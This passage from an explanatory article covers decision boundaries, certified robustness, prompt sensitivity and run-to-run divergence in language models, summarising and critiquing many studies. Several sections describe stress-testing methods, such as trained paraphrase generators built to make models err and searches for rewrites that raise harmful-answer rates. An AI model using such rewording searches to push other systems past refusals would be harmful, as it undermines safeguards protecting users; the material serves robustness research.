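Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The total changes fastest when x moves in the direction of w, and each unit of movement in that direction changes it by ‖w‖. With weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −5, the input (3, 4) has a total of 20. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away.

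Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no simple formula gives the exact distance. The usual estimate treats the network as linear in the area around the input. If m(x) is the score margin (the top class's score minus the runner-up's) and ∇m(x) is its gradient (how fast the margin changes with each feature of the input), then

distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

A network can give a high probability to its answer on an input that lies close to the decision boundary. Suppose that a network with two classes has a margin of 4 on one input, which the softmax turns into a probability of 98%. If the gradient has a norm (length) of 40, a change of about 0.1 to the input is enough to flip the answer. On another input the margin is only 0.5, a probability of 62%, but the gradient norm is 1, so a flip takes a change of about 0.5. The second input is five times as far from the boundary, so someone who checked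 only the least confident answers would miss the more fragile of the two.

The estimate ignores curvature, so it can be too low or too high. Suppose that, after a change of size t in the steepest direction, the confident input's margin is 4 − 40t + 150t². The slope at the start is still −40, but the margin never drops below 1.3, so the answer never flips in that direction. If the hesitant input's margin is 0.5 − t − 10t², it reaches zero at t = 0.18 instead of the estimated 0.5.

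### What a certified radius guarantees

A certified radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The best-known way to obtain one is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019 and which *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) summarises. The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

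R = σ z(p),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a 99% share gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and a 60% share gives only 0.13.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance R away, the share of noisy copies that stay on the near side equals the share of a standard normal distribution below R/σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary shape with the same share of votes is easier to cross, so the flat case gives a safe radius for every shape.

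The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, and this vote may differ from the classifier's answer to the original input. It holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because p is estimated from a limited number of copies. If the radius is large, the answer is stable but may still be wrong. An input with a small radius isn't necessarily fragile, since the true distance may be greater.

Such guarantees transfer poorly to text because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore use random edits in place of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some of the words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote over the edited versions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists other methods that substitute synonyms, delete tokens or alter single characters, and notes that some of them are hard to scale to large models.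 Each method defines a nearby input differently, so a certificate that covers deleted words does not cover synonym substitutions.

None of these ideas measures closeness in meaning, and there is no agreed way to measure it. "Is it safe to mix these?" and "Is it unsafe to mix these?" differ by two letters but have opposite answers. "Could I hurt myself by combining them?" shares few words with the second question but asks nearly the same thing. A certificate that allowed any one-word change would guarantee the same answer to the first two questions, so one of the answers would be wrong. Restricting the changes to a list of synonyms avoids this, but the guarantee is then only as good as the list. If "stop" is not listed as a synonym of "kill", the request about the frozen program could have a valid certificate and still get a different answer when "kill" is replaced with "stop".

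### Defining a boundary for a language model

A classifier has a fixed set of classes, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of texts. The easiest way to define a margin for a language model is to take one choice between two tokens, such as "A" and "B" in a multiple-choice test, and calculate the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For the chatbot that opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats. When the margin is tiny, rounding differences in the arithmetic can decide which token is more probable. This definition works well if one token settles the outcome, but less well for models that reason at length before they answer, because the margin at the final answer depends on the reasoning in that particular run.

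A developer can also define the boundary by setting a threshold on the probability of a behaviour. If the threshold for refusal is 50%, the locked-door prompt, which the chatbot refuses half the time, is on the boundary. For dangerous behaviour a developer would choose a much lower threshold, perhaps 1%. A probability threshold fits the developer's concerns better than a gap between tokens, but it takes many runs to tell which side of the boundary a prompt is on. With 1,000 runs, an estimate near 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer can't reliably distinguish a prompt with a true rate of 0.8% from one with a true rate of 1.2%.

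### The Decision Potential Surface

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible text as a separate class. A prompt lies on the boundary if two different texts tie for the highest probability. Each prompt gets the value

Φ = (ln P₁ − ln P₂)²,

where P₁ is the probability of the most likely text and P₂ that of the runner-up. Plotted over a collection of prompts, these values form a landscape, the Decision Potential Surface, and the boundary is wherever its height is zero.

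Nobody can compute Φ by going through all the texts. For a Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens, Liang and colleagues put the number of possible texts at about 10 to the power of 169,790. They instead run the model K times on each prompt and use the two most probable texts in the sample. The result is exact if the sample contains both the most likely text and the runner-up. By their analysis, a 90% chance of this requires about 3/P runs, where P is the runner-up's probability. That is 300 runs if P is 1% and 3 million if P is one in a million. The method therefore suits short answers. For long ones, Liang and colleagues suggest applying it to one token at a time.

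They also give a bound on the error that depends mainly on K and the spread of probabilities in the sample, but this bound can fail. Suppose the most likely text has a probability of 0.4, the second most likely has 0.0001, and about 600 million others have one in a billion each. A thousand runs will miss the second most likely text about 90% of the time. When they do, the estimate of Φ is 392 instead of 69, an error of 323, while the bound at 90% confidence is 34.

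In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the estimates stabilised as the number of runs rose from 10 to 20,000. The researchers used the estimate from 20,000 runs as their standard because the true value was unavailable. With 10,000 runs, the error was below 64 with 90% confidence. This error is in a squared quantity, and the square root of 64 is 8 nats, so a prompt exactly on the boundary could look like one whose top text is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the next. For a prompt with a gap of 20 nats, the same error would change the estimated gap by less than 2 nats, so the approximation is least accurate near the boundary, where accuracy matters most.

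A more basic difficulty is that Φ compares exact texts. In the earlier example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. Φ is 0.05, so the prompt appears to be almost on a boundary, although the model names Paris 90% of the time. Grouping the answers by meaning raises Φ to 4.8. Liang and colleagues make filtering out similar texts optional. This choice affects the interpretation of their maps of harmful requests, which became lower and flatter after safety training. They interpret the change as broad regions of refusal growing, but low values could also mean that the trained model has many equally likely ways to word a refusal.

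Their claim that changing the temperature does not move the boundary holds for a single token but not for whole texts. For example, a one-word answer might have a probability of 0.40 and a two-word answer 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. At a temperature of 2, the software adjusts the probabilities at each step separately, which changes the figures to 0.45 and 0.33 and reverses the ranking.

### How much wording matters

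In an early study, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes of format could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points (cited in Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Same Question, Different Answers*). Later models trained to follow instructions were steadier. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) measured how far a model's responses to reworded prompts differed from one another in meaning and style. The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, and 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

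Some of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Many benchmarks are scored by searching for an answer in a fixed format, or by comparing the probabilities of the option labels without reading what the model writes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but kept the questions the same. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for this result, which can't be right, since twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.) The models' rankings also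 became much more consistent across templates when a language model judged the answers.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That is a fair conclusion about average accuracy, but in their data the answers to individual questions varied more. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions overall, the model answered correctly under at least one template and incorrectly under at least one other. The figure was 48% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 12% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones.

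Faghih and colleagues studied this difference between averages and individual answers directly, with 13 models and four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. They then removed those that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They ran the models with settings meant to remove random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points between the original questions and the paraphrases, and never by more than 7.3. The results for GPT-4.1 show what this hides:

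| Benchmark | Change in accuracy when the majority label decides (points) | Questions where the original label differs from the majority | Questions with at least two different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −3.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

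Each answer is labelled correct, incorrect or, for the two sets of factual questions, "not attempted". Rewording barely changes GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA because the model loses about as many correct answers as it gains. Some of the flips are only between a wrong answer and no answer. Others may come from faulty paraphrases, since human checkers agreed that the two wordings were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions. Among six Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more consistent, and reasoning before answering also helped, but neither removed the flips.

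More recent measurements fit this pattern, and the figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) posed dilemmas such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and found no reliable shift in four models' overall choices across 262 reworded prompts. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated how exposed different work tasks were to automation. Across three rewordings of its instructions, 99.8% of the ratings stayed within one level of each other, but this measure counts a move to the next level as no change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four systems that examine slides of human tissue, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

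*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested a worse case by training a model to write paraphrases that cause errors, then using them on questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly. Across three sets of questions, 4.5% to 9.8% of the paraphrases led to a wrong answer, and 12% to 25% of the questions had at least one paraphrase that did. Ordinary users don't choose their words to cause errors, so they should see lower rates. Some of the errors might also have appeared if GPT-5 had been given the original wording again, because outsiders can't set its temperature to zero, so its answers can vary between runs. Comparing these rates with the error rate on repeats of the original wording would show how much of the effect comes from the paraphrases.

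These results suggest that newer models' average scores depend much less on wording than the early studies implied. The evidence that individual answers have become stable is weaker, especially for factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge.

### Small margins predict flips

If inputs near a boundary are the ones that flip, the margin on the original wording should identify them in advance. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested this with 4,200 French questions and six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They made a light and a heavy version of each question by removing apostrophes or accents, or by adding keyboard typos. The heavy versions changed about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typos.

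The heavy edits lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Yu and colleagues also sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into four groups by margin, which is the probability of the top answer minus that of the second. Flips to a wrong answer were most common in the group with the smallest margins, for all six models and both levels of editing. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, also had a noticeable number of flips in the next group. This result is useful because the margin can be computed from the original question alone, before anyone has written a variant.

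Yu and colleagues scored the answers by their probabilities, the kind of method that Hua and colleagues criticise. The criticism applies less here because the instructions and answer options were the same in every version of a question. The result is also consistent with the example of a confident answer that flips after a tiny change to the input. The margin is the numerator of the distance estimate, so inputs with small margins tend to be closer to the boundary unless their gradients are also small. A check based on margins alone will still miss confident answers with steep gradients.

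The same level of confidence can also be less trustworthy when the text contains errors. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability of 40% to 50%, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% of the time on the heavily edited ones. Spellchecking the heavily edited questions first recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy.

### An explanation from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the same kind of linear estimate to language models. A model turns a prompt into a list of internal numbers called a hidden state, h, which changes from layer to layer, and computes the next token from it. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and Δh the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as linear around h₀, gives

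ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ ln P(y | h₀) · Δh,

where y is the token of interest, usually the correct answer. The size of the right-hand side is at most ‖∇ ln P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖. Sensitivity can therefore be large if the model reacts steeply to changes in its hidden state, if rewording moves the hidden state a long way, or both. Replacing ln P with the log-probability gap between the top two tokens and rearranging gives the earlier formula, in which a flip requires a shift of at least the margin divided by the gradient norm.

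Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Prompts with the same meaning moved apart in the language models, whereas pictures of the same kind of object tended to move closer together through most of an image classifier. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average shift grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but the product of the two rose overall. When they forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive, which supports the idea that the shift is a cause of the sensitivity.

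In the same study, typos moved Qwen1.5-4B's hidden state furthest, followed by formatting errors such as stray spaces and capitals, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A typo often splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas replacing a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. Keyboard typos also did the most damage of the three kinds of heavy edit in the French results.

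The account explains how prompts with the same meaning can get different answers, but not how different the answers will be. The change reaches the upper limit only if the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient. If the hidden state moved in a random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the change would typically be about 2% of the limit, because two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. A shift of 70 may also be too large for a linear estimate, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation introduces errors. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive on an existing measure. The limit is therefore a reasonable way to compare related models, but it can't yet be used to predict whether rewording a particular prompt will change the answer.

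### Flagging inputs that are sensitive but look certain

A model that changes its answer when the wording changes is less of a problem if it also signals doubt. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for finding inputs where it doesn't:

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x).

S is the average divergence between the output distribution for the original input and those for several reworded versions. H is the entropy of the output distribution for the original. λ sets how much the entropy counts, and its suggested value is 1. A positive score means the answers change more with the wording than the model's uncertainty would suggest. The system withholds its answer when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

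The four invented prompts illustrate which inputs the score identifies. Suppose λ is 1, half the rewordings of the frozen-program request use "stop", and the divergence is Jensen–Shannon, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

| Prompt | Sensitivity, S | Entropy, H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked door | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
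| Frozen program | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Polish soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score flags only the frozen program. It does not flag the soup recipe or any wrong answer that stays the same under every rewording.

Hiremath and Hiremath also claim mathematical guarantees, and these don't hold up. Their main theorem concerns the worst-case risk, meaning the highest risk among all the allowed rewordings of an input. It states that this is at most

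R(x) + L × SUA(x) + κ(x),

where R is the risk on the original wording, L is a constant and κ is a correction for questions with several interpretations. Take the locked-door prompt and suppose that the chatbot refuses half the time under every wording. The risk is 0.5 throughout. With L = 1 and λ = 1, both of which the theorem permits here, and κ = 0, the limit is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The true worst case of 0.5 is far above it.

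The proof has several errors. One step adds and subtracts the same entropy term, and a later step drops the added term. Another step reverses an inequality. The proof also replaces the largest divergence among the rewordings with the average, which is smaller, so it isn't an upper bound. A simpler bound without the entropy term, that the worst-case risk is at most R plus the largest divergence, holds for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. But multiplying the divergence by a fixed constant doesn't make this bound hold for every divergence the paper allows. For example, total variation is 50 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions 50/50 and 51/49, and 500 times between 50/50 and 50.1/49.9.

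Even the corrected statement is about the wrong kind of risk. The paper defines R by drawing answers from the model's own distribution and comparing them with the model's most likely answer, so R measures the model's uncertainty, not its error rate. A model that is certain of a wrong answer has a risk of zero. The chatbot also has a risk of zero on the frozen-program request, because it is certain under each wording, even though its two responses are opposite.

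The guarantee for withholding answers also requires that the inputs a system still answers are no harder than average. This is doubtful because the score subtracts entropy, so inputs on which the model's output is most uncertain get the lowest scores and the system answers them. Hiremath and Hiremath recommend a separate entropy check for cases where the model lacks the information to answer, and this check would fix much of the problem in practice.

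The score could still be a useful warning sign, even without a guarantee. In the paper's experiments it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three tasks, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 for agreement between repeated runs. But the higher figures come from a model that the researchers had retrained to give stable answers and to match its uncertainty to its sensitivity. Without the two added training terms, the AUROC on question answering was 0.62, the same as for the standard model, so the improvement may come more from the training than from the score. The paper doesn't name the models or datasets, so the results are hard to check.

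### Can anyone list the boundary regions before release?

The weights of a linear classifier describe its whole boundary, so anyone can generate any number of points on it. Liang and colleagues show that, in a classifier's final internal representation, the boundary between any two classes is part of a flat surface. The last step of a language model, the choice of a next token, has the same form. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has about 11.5 billion pairs, and a developer could in principle write down the equation of the surface for each pair.

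The prompts that lead to these surfaces are hard to find. The surfaces lie in the space of hidden states, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards from a region of that space to all the texts that land in it. A developer cannot try every text either, since there are about 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues draw their maps from prompts in existing datasets, and software fills in the colours between the points. This makes the maps look complete, but a spot halfway between two prompts need not correspond to any text.

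In practice, a developer has to start from prompts already in hand, such as test questions and records of past conversations, and search outwards from them. The French results suggest measuring the margin for every prompt first, then rewording only those with the smallest margins. For a million prompts with short answers, measuring the margins takes a million runs. Rewording the quarter with the smallest margins ten times each takes another 2.5 million, compared with 10 million to reword everything. Rewording a random sample of the rest would show roughly how many confident but fragile inputs this method misses. Someone with access to the model's weights could also look for these inputs by computing gradients, but outside testers usually don't have that access.

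The search can use a trained paraphrase generator instead of random rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* trained one using the errors of a model with 3 billion parameters on one set of questions, and its paraphrases also caused errors in much larger models and on other sets. Wordings that push one model over a boundary therefore have some tendency to do the same to others, and a developer could collect them before a new model exists. The same kind of search can look for rewrites that raise the rate of harmful answers, and a trained predictor may be able to forecast sensitivity without testing every variant. But the search finds only the parts of the boundary near its starting points. If a new group of users brings a kind of request that nobody has collected, the developer has to wait until it arrives to measure its margin and try a few rewordings.

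## Chaos-like divergence during text generation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Two machines running the same model may round a number differently, choose different tokens at one point and produce different text from then on. Physicists call a system chaotic if tiny differences grow rapidly within it, and some researchers now apply the term to language models. Small differences do grow in these models, which helps explain why runs still vary at temperature zero, but it doesn't follow that nobody can predict what a model will do.

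### What chaos means

A system is deterministic if its present state fixes its whole future. A deterministic system is chaotic if its motion stays within bounds and two almost identical starting states nevertheless move apart exponentially. If δ(0) is the gap between the two states at the start, the gap after t steps is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt).

λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means small gaps grow on average, and a negative one means they shrink. The formula applies only while the gap is small, because states that stay within bounds can't move apart forever.

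A simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. The gap between two nearby starting numbers doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Two numbers that differ by one millionth are about a quarter of the full range apart after 18 steps. Knowing the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

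At temperature zero, a model uses greedy decoding, meaning it always takes the most probable token. This would give the same text every time if the arithmetic were exact. But computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Many models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078.

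Such errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two greedy runs of a model on the same question. At one point in the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. At the same point in the second run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have turned that lead into a tie.

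The model then computes every later token from a text that contains "have" instead of "know", so the rounding difference has become a difference in context. This can change which later tokens are nearly tied, and the two texts rarely become identical again.

Two runs are more likely to separate during a long answer because they can separate at any token. If the chance is 0.1% at each token, the chance that they have separated after n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 18% after 200 tokens and 86% after 2,000. The real chance varies from token to token, but the calculation shows why the outputs of models that reason at length are especially hard to reproduce.

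Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve set-ups, which differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together). One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons before it answers. In BF16, more than 90% of its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, diverged at some point between set-ups. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, only 2.2% did.

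The model's accuracy on MATH500 changed far less than the wording of its answers, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the twelve BF16 set-ups. On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 30 answers was right would give about the same spread, so a single greedy run on a small, difficult test is a poor measure of a model's usual accuracy.

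FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

### What deterministic inference removes

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that a language model's output at temperature zero varies mainly because the number of requests the server is handling varies. A common explanation is that a GPU's many processors finish in a different order each time, but the GPU programs that generate text, called kernels, normally give exactly the same result for exactly the same batch of requests. The batch changes with how busy the server is. When there are few requests, a kernel may split one long sum among several processors to keep them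 all occupied, and when there are many, each processor may handle whole sums by itself. The numbers are then added in a different order and rounded differently, which can change a user's answer.

Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise the lab's experiment. In 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, the model produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at token 103. The lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

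The fix slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5% for the lab's first version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adapted it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that adaptation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for deterministic output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. The paper's method therefore generates text with the fast kernels, checks it, and redoes the tokens that fail the check.

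Batch-invariant kernels also leave several other causes of variation in place:

| Cause of a difference between runs | Do batch-invariant kernels remove it? |
|---|---|
| Other requests on the server | Yes, if the model, software and type of GPU stay the same |
| Random sampling above temperature zero | No, but fixing the random seed can |
| A different type of GPU | No |
| Different serving software | No |
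| A change in the wording of the prompt | No |

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the distinction between the first two rows: a seed fixes the random draws, while the kernels fix the arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) notes that companies often serve one model with several kinds of GPU and software, so some variation remains in practice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that give identical results on different GPU types by restricting the arithmetic operations they use. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses the problem that two programs can each repeat their own results exactly but still produce different results from each other.

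Deterministic inference makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. If "know" and "have" are almost equally likely as the next word, the new kernels ensure only that the model picks the same one each time it gets the same prompt. A developer who repeats the prompt at temperature zero will see no variation, although a stray space in the prompt could still change the choice. To find out how sensitive the output is, the developer has to look at the alternatives the model did not choose.

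### Forking tokens

Most token changes have little effect on the final outcome. For example, a text usually reaches the same conclusion whether it uses "however" or "but". A forking token is one whose replacement would greatly change the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) looks for forking tokens in GPT-3.5's answers.

They first generated one answer to a prompt with greedy decoding. At each token in that answer, they listed up to ten alternatives to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They substituted each alternative in turn and had the model complete the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. They then combined these answers, weighted by the probabilities of the alternatives, into an outcome distribution for each position, which estimates how likely each final answer would be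 if the model restarted from that point.

In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on it was almost certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Measured only at the end of the text, the model's confidence would have been nearly 100%, compared with about 40% at the start. Other tokens that changed the likely answer were harder to anticipate. In a question about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

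Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to find change points, where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly. They also estimated survival, the chance of getting through the whole text without sampling an alternative that leads to a very different outcome distribution. If h_t is the total probability of such alternatives at token t, survival is the product of (1 − h_t) over all the tokens. (The paper prints one minus the product of the h_t, but that would be close to 1 for any long text, so the results presumably come from the standard formula.)

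| Task | Answers with at least one change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, free answer (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

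There is reason for some caution about the low survival figures, which suggest that most answers could easily have gone another way. Bigelow and colleagues weight each completion by its probability, even though likely completions already turn up more often in a random sample. For long texts, this can give one completion nearly all the weight. If the tokens of one 100-token completion have an average probability of 0.90 and those of another have 0.85, the first counts about 300 times as much. An estimate that rests on one or two completions will fluctuate, and some of the fluctuations will look like forks. This might explain why the coin-flip task has a survival of only 0.20 despite having no change points. The change points are more trustworthy because the statistical model detects a shift only if it lasts for several tokens.

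The method is also expensive. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, or $2 at GPT-3.5's price, so the study covered only 30 questions per task.

Flagging the tokens at which the model is most uncertain takes less compute. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) warns that this often picks out choices that make little difference, such as the one between "company" and "company's", and recommends testing each alternative by completing the text from it several times. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch in difficult mathematics problems. On AIME'24, 83% of the branching points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, often at a variable, a digit or an operator.

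### Three studies of chaos in language models

Forks show that small differences can have large effects. Calling the process chaotic is a stronger claim, because chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially at a characteristic rate. Three studies have tried to measure that growth, each in a different part of the system.

The first looked at growth from layer to layer within the network. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. If a disturbance has size δ_m at layer m and size δ_n at layer n, the exponent is

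λ = ln(δ_n / δ_m) / (n − m).

The experiments used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers. One experiment, illustrated with the input "Cats are animals", changed a single activation by 0.01, or by 1% of its value, and measured the effect on the next layer. The disturbance mostly shrank in the early layers and grew in the deep ones. Another experiment set the smallest 5% of activations in each layer to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%.

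In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) instead tracked how differences between runs changed from token to token. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. Before each run, they added a tiny random disturbance to the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens). They then compared the hidden states of different runs as the text grew longer.

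In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs at first chose the same tokens, and the gap between their hidden states often shrank. Then one token differed and the gap jumped. Jaca and colleagues also calculated how much each component of the network can enlarge a small difference. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, could both enlarge differences throughout the network. Normalisation, which rescales the activations, counteracted this growth. They repeated the component analysis, but not the comparison of whole runs, on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

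*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied a loop that feeds a weighted average of all the token embeddings back into the model after each step, instead of a single chosen token. The weights are the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "Sorry" plus 0.4 times that of "Sure". The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one.

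Jones ran this loop in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature or adding a fixed vector to the model's activations switched the loop between repeating text and chaos with a positive Lyapunov exponent. On one map of settings for the smallest model, the median exponent of the chaotic loops was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1% in about 110 steps.

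Jones also ran the same loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, with different batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. In BF16, loops of both kinds diverged numerically within a step or two at almost every setting, so whether a loop is chaotic matters much less for reproducibility there.

### Is ordinary text generation chaotic?

Jones makes the strongest case for chaos, but it concerns the averaging loop, which Jones explicitly distinguishes from ordinary sampled generation with a growing context. In the loop, a small change in the probabilities always changes the next input slightly. Such a change usually has no effect in ordinary generation, because the model still picks the same token and feeds back the same embedding.

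The layer exponents of Li and colleagues are harder to interpret. A Lyapunov exponent describes growth over a long time under one fixed rule, whereas a network has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights. The activations also grow by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, so a disturbance that grew at the same rate would have a positive exponent even though it remained the same fraction of the activations. The drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of chaos, because removing activations at every layer damages the model repeatedly, while chaos concerns the effects of a single tiny change.

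Jaca and colleagues come closest to studying the generation that users see. They observed a series of jumps rather than smooth exponential growth, and they say that because tokens are discrete, they cannot make a robust global estimate of the largest exponent. They therefore also measure how many tokens two runs generate before they first differ. That number is useful, but it depends on how soon a near-tie comes up as well as on how fast differences grow.

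In one of their own experiments, the model could attend only to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, the disturbed prompt left the window while the two runs were still choosing the same tokens, and the runs never diverged. A language model can therefore erase a small difference completely, whereas a gap in the doubling example never disappears by itself. With larger windows, the disturbed prompt remains visible to the model and can influence every later choice, so part of the divergence comes from a disturbance that persists.

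The measurements of individual components don't settle the question either, because a component that can stretch some differences may not stretch the ones that arise. In Jones's loops, the maximum stretch from a single step was nearly as large for repeating text as for chaos. Only the combined effect of several steps distinguished the two.

"Chaos-like" is therefore a reasonable description of ordinary generation if it means that tiny differences sometimes have large effects, but these studies do not establish chaos in the strict sense.

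### Does chaos rule out prediction?

Even if ordinary generation turned out to be chaotic, it might still be possible to predict properties such as whether the model refuses, because these can stay the same when the text changes. The exact text would be unpredictable beyond a short horizon, since nobody can know a model's state exactly and small errors would grow exponentially.

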